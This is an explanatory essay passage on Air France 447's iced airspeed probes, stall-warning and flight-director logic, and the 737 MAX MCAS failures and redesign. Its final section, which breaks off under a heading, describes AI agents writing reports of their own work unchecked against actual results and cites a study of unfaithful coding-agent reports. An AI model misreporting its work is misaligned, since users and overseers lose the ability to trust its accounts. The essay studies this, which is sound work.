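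At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and sounded its alarm. The right-seat pilot said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected with large sidestick movements while also pulling the nose up. Within ten seconds the pitch had reached 11°, compared with about 2.5° in cruise. The left-hand speed display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16 the other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds".

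The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate that uses up speed very quickly. An airliner would lose nearly a fifth of its true airspeed in gaining 3,000 feet even if its engines balanced the drag, and at first this aircraft's engines were set below the power needed for level flight. The left-seat pilot noticed the climb and several times asked the right-seat pilot to descend. The right-seat pilot pushed the nose down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

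The left-hand speed display was correct again by about 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings, and showed 223 knots. At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The right-seat pilot selected full thrust and pulled back again. About 15 seconds later, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots. The ice had cleared more than three minutes before the crash.

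The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, when the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and descending at 10,000 feet a minute. Its angle of attack was over 40°. The nose was still up, and for half a minute the right-seat pilot held his sidestick back and fully to the left. He later made some nose-down inputs, but they were not enough to recover. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

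### Why voting did not help

The flight control computers normally use the median of the three airspeed readings. If one reading moves too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, they reject both. They also check whether the chosen speed has dropped by more than 30 knots in one second, in order to detect ice in several probes at once. This check worked almost immediately on Flight 447.

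By comparing the airspeed readings, the computers quickly detected that they were unreliable. But the comparison could not supply a correct reading, and the computers had no other source of airspeed. They switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the automatic protection against a stall, and left the crew to fly by hand.

If, for example, each probe fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

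Now suppose that a tenth of each probe's failures come from something that strikes all three together. This shared cause alone produces 10 wrong votes in 10,000. The remaining failures, at 0.9 in 100 for each probe, add about 2.4 more, for a total of about 12. The shared cause therefore accounts for about four out of five wrong votes.

| Share of each probe's failures that strike all three | Wrong votes per 10,000 |
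|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| One tenth | 12 |
| One half | 51 |
| All | 100 |

In the last row, three probes are no better than one. Icing by crystals probably belongs near that end of the table, since the probes share a design and fly through the same cloud. The probes do not ice at exactly the same time, and on Flight 447 the speeds dropped a few seconds apart, which is why comparing them could reveal the fault. But the BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and in two of them, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds matched and were both wrong.

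### What the crew were told

The central screen that lists faults showed the consequences of the lost speed readings, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change to alternate law. It did not show that the computers had rejected the speed data, so the crew had to work that out for themselves.

The left-seat pilot read the messages aloud in a disorganised way. One gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have made flying too fast seem like the main danger. The BEA believes the accumulated messages made the problem look much more complicated than a loss of airspeed readings.

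The false speeds had also corrupted other readings. The air data units correct static pressure for the effect of speed, so the collapse in indicated speed lowered the altitude shown on the right-hand display by about 330 feet and produced a false descent reading of around 600 feet a minute. The right-seat pilot took over at almost the same moment, and he may have pulled back partly to correct the apparent loss of height.

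The other pilot then tried to help by switching the right-hand display to unit 3, a sensible step if unit 2 had failed. But unit 2 was about to recover and unit 3 was not, so the pilot who was flying saw a wrong speed for longer.

### A stall warning that went silent in the stall

The stall warning on an A330 relies on the angle-of-attack vanes, which the ice crystals had not blocked. It should have been independent of the speed sensors, but its designers had also made it depend on speed readings.

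A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, so the computers lower the stall warning's threshold as the aircraft flies faster. At cruising speed the threshold is only about 1.5° above the normal angle. When all three Mach readings dropped sharply, the computers used the threshold for a slow aircraft, about 10°. This probably explains why the warning sounded for only about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. With correct Mach numbers, it should have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again for two seconds soon after.

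The left-seat pilot asked, "What is that?" The stall warning stopped almost at once and other alarms were sounding, so it was easy to dismiss as another symptom of the fault. On Qantas 72, the brief stall warnings had been false.

The continuous stall warning that began at 2:10:51 was correct and lasted 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and this warning, and people under a heavy workload often miss sounds that conflict with what they see. The right-seat pilot may also have believed that the computers would not let the aircraft stall, which was true in normal operation but not in alternate law. His use of full thrust suggests that he noticed the warning, but he did not lower the nose.

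The stall warning stopped just after the captain came back. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The rule had a reasonable purpose, since a vane without enough airflow may not line up properly and could set off false alarms. But the aircraft was now falling with its nose up, and air was meeting the speed probes from well below. They read under 60 knots, even though they were clear of ice and the aircraft was moving much faster.

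Ice produced false speed readings, which led to the handling that caused the stall. The stall then produced more false speed readings, which stopped the stall warning. Like the unlit valve light at Three Mile Island, the silence was ambiguous, because the warning could be silent both in normal flight and in a full stall.

At about 2:12:17 the right-seat pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid, and the stall warning sounded again. Anyone judging by the warning alone would have concluded that pushing forward was a mistake. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. The English translation of the BEA report is inconsistent about which inputs restarted it, since one passage links two of the restarts to nose-up inputs. The nose-down account fits the 60-knot rule better.

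This rule cannot explain how the aircraft got into the stall, because the warning had already sounded for most of a minute. It probably did more to hinder the captain in working out what was wrong. He entered a cockpit where the warning stopped and started, one co-pilot said they had lost control, and the other said they had tried everything. By then the stall was so deep that even an extremely determined crew who understood the situation well might not have recovered.

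### Flight directors and the speed arrow

The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose to follow the path the computers have calculated. The flight director needs valid data from at least two air data units. Without that data, the bars vanish but the system stays switched on, and the bars return automatically about a second after two units agree again. The autopilot comes back only if a pilot presses a button.

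On Flight 447 the bars disappeared and returned several times. Before the speed readings failed, the bars were directing the pilots to hold 35,000 feet. When they returned at 2:10:26, they were in a different mode that aimed for a fixed rate of climb.

| Period when the bars were visible | What they directed |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
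| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

When the flight director bars came back, the computers had apparently adopted the aircraft's rate of climb at that moment as their target. A pilot who assumed that the bars were still guiding him to his cruising altitude would have followed them upwards. The change of mode appeared as a short label on the display, and neither pilot called it out.

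Investigators had to reconstruct what the bars had shown, because the flight data recorder had stored whether they were visible but not their position. The calculation needed the speed from unit 2, which the recorder had not stored either. The BEA estimated that speed from other recorded data, the memories of recovered computers and maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted. For some seconds, it could work out only the highest position the horizontal bar might have had.

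The BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the right-seat pilot. During the stall warning, his aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. The bars may have led him to aim for a pitch of about 12.5°, which was also the figure in the stall warning procedure for take-off. The evidence is indirect, because no recording shows where he was looking, and the bars do not explain his first and most damaging pull on the stick. When the bars first switched to the climb mode, they indicated that he should lower the nose somewhat, because the aircraft was climbing even faster than 6,000 feet a minute.

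The speed display also includes an arrow that shows what the speed will be in ten seconds if the trend continues. When a probe cleared, its reading jumped from a very low value to the true one, and the arrow registered the jump as acceleration. For several seconds around the start of the stall warning, it may have indicated that the aircraft was speeding up considerably when it was slowing down. The right-seat pilot later said he had the impression they "have speed", and he reduced the engines to idle. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalling wing and the noise of the air for signs of flying too fast.

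The speed scale normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will sound, but this mark was missing because it disappears when the computers reject all three air data units. The pilots also had no display of the angle of attack. During the stall warning, the bars and the arrow encouraged the wrong response, and nothing on the displays specifically warned of a stall.

### What was still reliable

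The pitch reading was reliable throughout because it came from gyroscopes and did not depend on the air outside. The engine instruments also worked. The altitude readings were wrong by a few hundred feet at worst, which hardly mattered once the aircraft had climbed 2,000 feet. The left-seat pilot used them correctly when he compared all three and said, "according to all three you're climbing".

At a given weight and height, pitch and thrust largely determine an aircraft's speed, so a crew can fly safely without a speed reading by setting those two. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew switches off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, sets a memorised pitch and thrust, and then looks up more exact values in a table. The memorised pitch for high altitude was 5°, which would probably have caused a gentle climb at first but kept the aircraft well away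 from 11°. Leaving the pitch alone would also have worked for a while. In the BEA's simulation with no pilot input, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

The same instruments could have revealed the stall later. The angle of attack is roughly the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going:

angle of attack ≈ pitch + angle of descent

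At the end of the recording, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and moving over the ground at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45°, and with its nose 16° above the horizon, its angle of attack was about 61°, leaving wind aside. A frightened crew could not be expected to calculate this, but a large nose-up pitch combined with a very fast descent is the sign of a stall, and both quantities were available.

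Ground speed, which the inertial units calculate without using the probes, could also have exposed the original fault. The BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet with a 30-knot headwind. If ice makes its indicated Mach number drop from 0.8 to 0.3, the calculated airspeed falls from 461 knots to 182, while the ground speed remains 431. The computers then calculate a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 knots. A change from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind is far less likely than a blocked probe.

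These reliable readings did not help much because the crew had no clear idea which ones to trust. The left-seat pilot switched the right-hand display's inertial source as well as its air data source, which suggests that he was no longer sure of the pitch either. At 2:12:02, after the deep stall had made the speeds invalid again, he said, "we have no valid indications". He was wrong, but the mistake was understandable after two minutes of contradictory warnings and displays.

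None of the 13 other crews whose flights the BEA studied appears to have applied the unreliable airspeed procedure. Air France's version reserved the memorised actions for cases where the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, and crews tended to associate that condition with being close to the ground. A crew who saw no such danger went to a longer checklist, which did not remind them to turn off the flight directors. Flight 447's co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but without the many fault messages they faced in the accident.

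### What Airbus and the regulators knew

Airbus and the French regulator had dealt with icing in the A330's probes before. In 2001, after earlier losses of speed readings, the regulator ordered airlines to replace the original Goodrich probes by the end of 2003 with either a newer Goodrich model or the C16195AA from the French manufacturer Thales. The accident aircraft had the Thales model.

The certification rules did not cover the conditions in which these probes failed. They required tests in supercooled water (droplets that stay liquid below freezing) down to −40°C and up to 30,000 feet. All 13 events in the BEA study happened above that height, 12 of them in air colder than −40°C. Airbus's own stricter requirements included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet, and scientists did not know exactly what high clouds contained.

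In September 2007, Airbus recommended that airlines replace the AA probe with a newer Thales model, the BA, saying it coped better with water and severe icing. Thales had designed the BA to deal with heavy rain at low altitude. In November 2008, Airbus removed the claim about icing from its recommendation. Three months later, Thales compared the two models in icing conditions more extreme than the specifications required, and the BA did better. Air France had begun replacing its probes by the time of the accident.

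Ten airlines had reported 16 incidents to Airbus in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. Nine happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. In six of the 16, the stall warning sounded briefly. Airbus found that the systems had worked as designed each time. It kept the failure in the "major" category, the second lowest of four, so it did not have to notify the regulator of each case.

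After two such incidents, a small airline, Air Caraïbes, decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and wrote to the French regulator. In September 2008, the regulator asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had taken over responsibility for the aircraft type, whether it would make the replacement mandatory. EASA discussed the question with Airbus in December and March. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, it replied that it would not. It left the classification unchanged, said that nobody could yet explain the increase in incidents in 2008, and asked Airbus for a yearly report on the trend.

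EASA's decision was not baseless. Every reported flight had landed safely, and it was uncertain how much the newer probe would help with ice crystals. But 16 safe outcomes were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. Suppose, hypothetically, that one icing event in 30 led to a crash. The chance that 16 events would all end safely would be

(29 ÷ 30)¹⁶ ≈ 0.58

A record like the real one would have been more likely than not. Yet at the 2008 rate of nine events a year, a crash would have happened about every three years.

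The "major" category also depended on Airbus's assumption that crews had trained in the procedure. The later BEA study found that crews rarely used the procedure and often distrusted the stall warning, and that some did not identify unreliable airspeed at all. Some of this evidence existed in crew reports and flight data before June 2009, but a review that checked only whether the equipment had worked as designed was unlikely to find it.

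The closest precedent was an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, which lost at least two probes to ice on 12 November 2003. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots made the same first mistake as the Flight 447 crew and pulled back on the stick, one of them all the way, and the pitch reached 13°. The stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the Flight 447 crew, they believed it, and they pushed the nose down firmly each time. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

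### Who caused the crash

The BEA described the accident as a chain of six events, beginning with the disagreement between the airspeed readings. The other five were the crew's inappropriate control inputs, failure to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure, late and insufficient correction of the climb, failure to recognise the approaching stall, and failure to diagnose the stall once it had happened. The BEA does not assign blame, and its analysis also covers the cockpit displays, training and the handling of earlier incidents.

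The BEA also asked whether another crew would have done the same, which helps separate these pilots' mistakes from weaknesses in the system. It found that any crew would normally be surprised by the disconnection, and that failing to use the procedure and doubting the stall warning were not specific to this crew. It had more difficulty explaining why the right-seat pilot kept pulling back. Its suggestions included his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, the aircraft's unusual handling in alternate law, and task overload.

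French prosecutors charged Airbus and Air France with involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges, but they appealed the acquittals. By the end of an eight-week appeal trial in late 2025, they were asking for convictions.

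On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, ruled that they were "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. According to Thestival's *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus*, a Greek news report, the court faulted Air France for not training its pilots to deal with iced probes and not informing crews well enough. It faulted Airbus for underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and not warning airlines urgently. Both companies deny this, and Airbus has stressed the crew's errors.

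The two courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes, but it was difficult to determine what would have happened without them. One argument for the acquittal is that other crews with equally poor preparation had got through the same failure. Another is that no one can be certain that the newer probes would have stayed clear of ice that night, or that better training would have stopped the right-seat pilot from pulling back on the stick.

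The conviction is defensible in that a crash can have several necessary causes, and the pilots' errors do not cancel the earlier ones. Without the icing, the crew would have had nothing to misjudge, and better training might well have prevented the crash even after the first pull on the stick. The word "solely" is harder to defend as a description of events, since the crew of the TAM flight recovered from a similar start. It makes more sense as a judgement about legal responsibility than as a denial that the pilots' actions mattered.

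Both companies said they would take the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). A lawyer for the families said a third trial was possible if that court found fault with the verdict. No press report of a later ruling had appeared by early October 2026.

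## Cockpit changes after 2009 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Changes to the A330 began long before any court ruled on Flight 447. Regulators required different speed probes and changed the tests for them, manufacturers developed other ways to calculate speed, and airlines trained pilots to fly for a few minutes without a speed reading.

### Probes and ice crystals

On 31 August 2009, three months after the accident, EASA banned the Thales AA probe from the A330 and A340. Airlines had to fit a Goodrich model in at least two of the three positions and could use the newer Thales BA in the third. This made the probes slightly less alike, but at least two were still the same model and all three flew through the same clouds.

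The BEA recommended that EASA find out what high clouds contain and change its certification tests to match. A European research programme, High Altitude Ice Crystals, flew an instrumented jet into tropical storm clouds from Darwin in 2014 and from Cayenne in 2015. Regulators acted before all the results were in. American rules from January 2015 and European rules from that March require makers of new airliner designs to show that the probes work in ice crystals as well as in supercooled water. The rules don't apply to aircraft that were already certified, so the fix for the A330s then in service was the replacement probes.

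### Calculating speed from the angle of attack

Airbus had developed a backup speed scale before the accident and sold it as an option. It uses the angle-of-attack vanes instead of air pressure, which works because in steady flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight:

weight = ½ × sea-level air density × *V*² × wing area × *C*

Here *V* is the indicated speed, and *C* is the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the angle of attack. Solving for speed gives

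*V* = √(2 × weight ÷ (sea-level air density × wing area × *C*))

At a given weight, each angle of attack below the stall therefore corresponds to one speed. Suppose that an airliner cruises at 275 knots with an angle of attack of 2.5°, and that *C* is proportional to the angle plus 2°. If the vane reads 8°, the speed is 275 × √(4.5 ÷ 10), or about 184 knots.

Airbus's scale shows green, amber and red bands instead of a number, and the pilot keeps the marker in the green. The pilot doesn't need to know the aircraft's weight, because at low speeds a wing stalls at about the same angle whatever the weight. When the crew switch off all three air data units, the scale appears and altitude from satellite positioning replaces the pressure altitude.

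Crews are not allowed to use the scale above 25,000 feet, where the stalling angle depends strongly on Mach number, so it would not have helped the Flight 447 crew.

The newer Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, replaces the normal reading with a speed calculated from the angle of attack when its measured speeds become unreliable. The Airbus A350 can also calculate a backup speed and show it as a number. Both calculations have to allow for acceleration, because in a turn or a pull-up the wings carry more than the aircraft's weight.

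A speed calculated from angle of attack needs no pitot probes but still relies on the angle-of-attack vanes, which can also freeze. On 5 November 2014, as a Lufthansa A321 climbed out of Bilbao, two of its three vanes froze at nearly the same angle. The computers rejected the third vane, which was correct, so a speed calculated from the two frozen vanes would also have been wrong. The angle that triggers the stall protection falls as Mach number rises. It eventually fell below the frozen reading, and the computers pushed the nose down against the pilot's input. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew recovered by switching off air data units, which put the computers into alternate law and removed the protection. EASA then made a similar step an emergency procedure.

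### What the crew see and what they practise

In December 2010 EASA warned that when two wrong airspeed readings agreed, the flight director bars could reappear and the autopilot could become available again, possibly with an abrupt pitch command. It ordered a procedure to keep crews from using either system too soon, and later software for the A330 and A340 blocks the autopilot in these conditions. In 2012 the BEA asked EASA to consider requiring crews to restore the bars themselves. The BEA also wanted the bars to disappear, or to direct a recovery, whenever the stall warning sounded.

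The BEA also asked for a review of the rule that silenced the stall warning below 60 knots. One possible change is to keep the warning sounding if it was already on when the speeds became invalid, so that pushing the nose down would not seem to set it off.

The pitch and thrust that pilots memorise for flying without a speed reading depend on height. Airbus crews use 15° with full thrust just after take-off, 10° with climb thrust below 10,000 feet, and 5° with climb thrust above that. Boeing 737 crews with the flaps up use 4° and 75% of the engines' rated fan speed. These settings can replace the speed reading only if the crew realise they need them. Some newer Airbus aircraft now display a message to the crew that all the speeds are uncertain.

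Stall training changed more than any display. Pilots had practised recovering from an approaching stall by applying full thrust and losing as little height as possible, which encouraged them to keep the nose up. Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers agreed on a common procedure that starts with lowering the nose, even if the aircraft loses height. A crash near Buffalo in February 2009, in which the captain pulled back on the controls despite a correct stall warning, added to the pressure for reform in the United States. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule that required airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators by 2019. From 2016, European airlines had to add training in preventing and recovering from such upsets.

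The BEA's investigators had found a gap in what pilots practised. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that one of them said crews got little training in the A330's backup modes because in cruise the change to them "never happens". He thought learning how to respond when the autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet was more important than learning about the change of mode itself.

Training a pilot to lower the nose at every stall warning makes sense only if most warnings are genuine. The ATSB's *Stall warnings in high capacity aircraft* (2013) covers 245 reports from Australian operations between 2008 and 2012. At least 169 involved genuine warnings, and only six warnings lasted longer than two seconds. None led to a stall. The ATSB advised crews to treat every warning as real, even one that might be spurious. Responding to a brief warning in cruise does little harm, but a false warning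 that continues close to the ground is much harder to handle.

In 2011 the BEA asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display for pilots, but neither agency required one. The display was optional on the 737 MAX, and because of a software mistake, an important alert worked only if the airline had bought the display.

### Two crashes from one vane

The 737 MAX is the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. It has larger engines, mounted further forward, which make the nose easier to pull up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the wing-like surface at the tail. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

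Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. If the pilot moved it back with the electric trim switches and the vane still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later. A pilot who reversed only 2° each time would have the stabiliser 2.5° out of place after five activations and corrections.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the false angle also caused errors in the airspeed and altitude readings on his side. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

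The same aircraft had flown from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault the evening before. That crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor and finished the flight. In the maintenance log, they reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed but left out the continuous stall warning and the runaway stabiliser, so the mechanics didn't know what had happened.

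The MAX was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack readings differed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update, but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors, partly because it would have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

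After the crash the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell crews how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left vane's reading had jumped to about 75° soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15°. The pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had probably struck the vane.

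Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to recognise a false activation and respond to it within four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012, with results he considered catastrophic. One of the three crews that faced a false activation in flight did save the aircraft, but the simulator test is better evidence because the test pilot worked for the manufacturer.

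The committee also published a December 2018 FAA estimate that MCAS, if not corrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying with the revised procedure while Boeing worked on new software. EASA had made a similar choice about the iced probes two months before Flight 447. Both regulators relied on a crew procedure to compensate for a known weakness in the equipment.

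Regulators had been slow to see the risk partly because they lacked a full picture of MCAS. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that nobody had adequately presented MCAS to the agency as new or critical during the original approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, conducted by regulators from several countries, found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA did not describe the function as a whole. EASA concluded that weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment kept the company from identifying the danger of relying on one vane.

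### The redesign

The FAA (2020) identified three faults specific to MCAS, which were its use of one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The new software addresses each of them and adds a more general check:

1. The flight control computers compare both vanes. If the readings differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight and a light tells the crew.
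2. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It can't activate again until the angle has returned to normal.
3. It can never move the stabiliser so far that a pilot can't counteract it by pulling on the control column.
4. The two computers check each other's stabiliser commands, and the system stops any unintended nose-down command that the crew couldn't easily correct, whatever caused it.

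The first rule alone would have kept MCAS off on both accident flights. The second and third matter if both vanes are wrong by similar amounts, as the A321's were, because the comparison would not detect the error. MCAS could then activate, but it would push only once and with limited force.

Two vanes are enough for MCAS because the software doesn't have to decide which one is right. EASA's test flights confirmed that the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without MCAS, so the software can safely switch it off whenever the vanes disagree. Suppose each vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours. With one vane, MCAS could wrongly push the nose down that often. With two, the aircraft would lose MCAS twice as often as a single vane fails, but a wrong push would require both vanes to fail in the same way at about the same time. The chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion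 if the failures are independent, and higher if they share a cause. An A330 can't respond to doubtful airspeed this way, because its crew still need to know how fast they are flying.

EASA looked beyond MCAS and found that damage to one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the stabiliser could also have moved the stabiliser without a command. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. American regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021.

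After the redesign, one failed vane could still confuse a crew. Its reading feeds the speed and altitude calculations and the stall warning, so the displays could disagree and the control column could shake. EASA's simulator tests showed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work. The agency had it rewritten, and the new version lets pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker.

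### The third source in 2026

EASA wanted Boeing to go further and, according to FlightGlobal, asked it to consider a third vane. Boeing studied the idea and decided against it. The 737's separate computers each read their own sensors, so adding another would have taken a lot of engineering. EASA accepted that it had no formal requirement for a third sensor. The FAA had opposed EASA's proposal for a third, calculated source, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021).

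Boeing agreed to develop an enhanced angle-of-attack system for the MAX 10, the largest version, and then fit it to the rest of the fleet. Press reports have often called the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, while US law calls it a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system". Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* uses the phrase "third source" but describes the system as five software monitors that track the two existing vanes.

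Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes how the monitors work. A healthy vane rotates briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off and returns to near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. After a bird strike, a vane can swing to a very high angle and lose the current to its heater. If a vane behaves abnormally, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and the side of the faulty vane.

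These monitors produce a validity flag rather than a third measurement. Their advantage over a vote is that they check each vane separately against its expected behaviour, so two vanes that fail together can't pass just because they agree. From Boeing's description, the after-take-off check should have caught the Lion Air vane, and the bird-strike check would probably have caught the Ethiopian one if the NTSB and the BEA were right about the cause. A fault that none of the five monitors covers could still go undetected.

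Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation and reported that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own test on past failures. If there were 30 such failures, a system that misses one in 20 would have about a 21% chance of catching them all. If the engineers also used those records to design the monitors, the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

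A new switch also lets the pilots turn off a stall warning that won't stop. Canada's regulator insisted on a way to do this because the noise and vibration interfere with flying. A crew could silence a true warning, but the "AOA FAIL" message gives them some basis for judging whether the warning is true.

The system arrived much later than regulators expected. In October 2020 Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, estimated that it would take 20 to 24 months (Fortune, 2020). The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, four years later than his longest estimate. Congress had meanwhile made the system mandatory. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties two deadlines to the MAX 10's certification. New MAX aircraft of any version will need the system from October 2027, and those already flying by October 2029. Boeing must pay for the work.

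Most of the retrofit is therefore still to come. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026 and expects the first MAX 10 deliveries in 2027 (Boeing, 2026). On 3 December, Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada's regulator was within weeks of approving the MAX 10. If the last aircraft receive the system in October 2029, the retrofit will finish almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

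### Did the lesson travel?

Australia's final report on Qantas 72, in which false angle-of-attack data from one unit made the aircraft pitch down, came out in December 2011, a few months after Boeing launched the MAX. Boeing had more than four years to take the report into account before it extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016 and gave it more power over the stabiliser.

The A330 that pitched down in 2008 was nevertheless better protected than the MAX, which moved the stabiliser without comparing sensor readings. Airbus's software repair fixed a subtle flaw in how the A330 compared readings, and a designer who had studied that repair closely might not have noticed that the MAX made no comparison at all.

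Boeing could have learned this from its own aircraft as well as from Airbus. Its KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force has a version of MCAS that compares two angle-of-attack vanes and disengages if they disagree. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people, after one faulty radio altimeter read −8 feet and the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, although the other altimeter was working. The 787 already had a system for calculating airspeed, and Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained internally in 2019 that managers had refused to put a similar one on the MAX because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. His complaint is an allegation, but the House committee documented the same pressure elsewhere. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

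The 737's age made this easier, because rules for modified aircraft let a manufacturer keep older designs that it couldn't certify on a new type. EASA notes that successive versions of the 737 relied increasingly on angle-of-attack data while keeping the original layout of separate computers. Ky told the European Parliament that the rules needed review to keep regulators from approving something "no longer state-of-the-art". FlightGlobal reported that EASA also found several systemic problems in Boeing's design processes and concluded that the MCAS failings were "not an isolated case".

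Other lessons from 2009 did spread between companies when manufacturers worked together or regulators wrote a requirement that applied to everyone. Airbus and Boeing adopted the same stall recovery procedure, and the ice-crystal rules bind both. But nobody turned the lesson of Qantas 72 into a general rule that automatic systems must not push the nose down based on data from one vane, so the FAA could approve the MAX without asking whether Boeing had learned that lesson.

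## AI systems that misreport their own work, 2023 to 2026

In a reactor or an airliner, engineers can test the sensor, the computer and the display separately. This is harder with an AI agent, because the model that does the work usually also writes the account of what it did.

### How an agent comes to report on itself

An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and software that runs the commands the model writes in an agreed format. The software adds the result of each command to the text the model reads next, and the process repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. For example, an agent that tidies a folder might list the files, create a subfolder, move the files into it and finish with "Your files are in the new folder".

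The software keeps a transcript of the commands and their results. The model writes its closing message from that transcript, but usually nothing checks the message against the disk. The model may have based its sentence about the files on a fresh listing of the subfolder, which would make the sentence a direct indication. It may instead have relied only on having sent the move command, in which case the sentence shows a commanded state, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. The user can't tell from the wording which it is.

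Users can often read the transcript of an AI system's work, but many don't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand a task to a coding agent (one that writes and runs software) and come back later to read its report. On long jobs, another agent may continue from the same report, so an error in it can spread before anyone sees it.

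### Actions assumed to have succeeded

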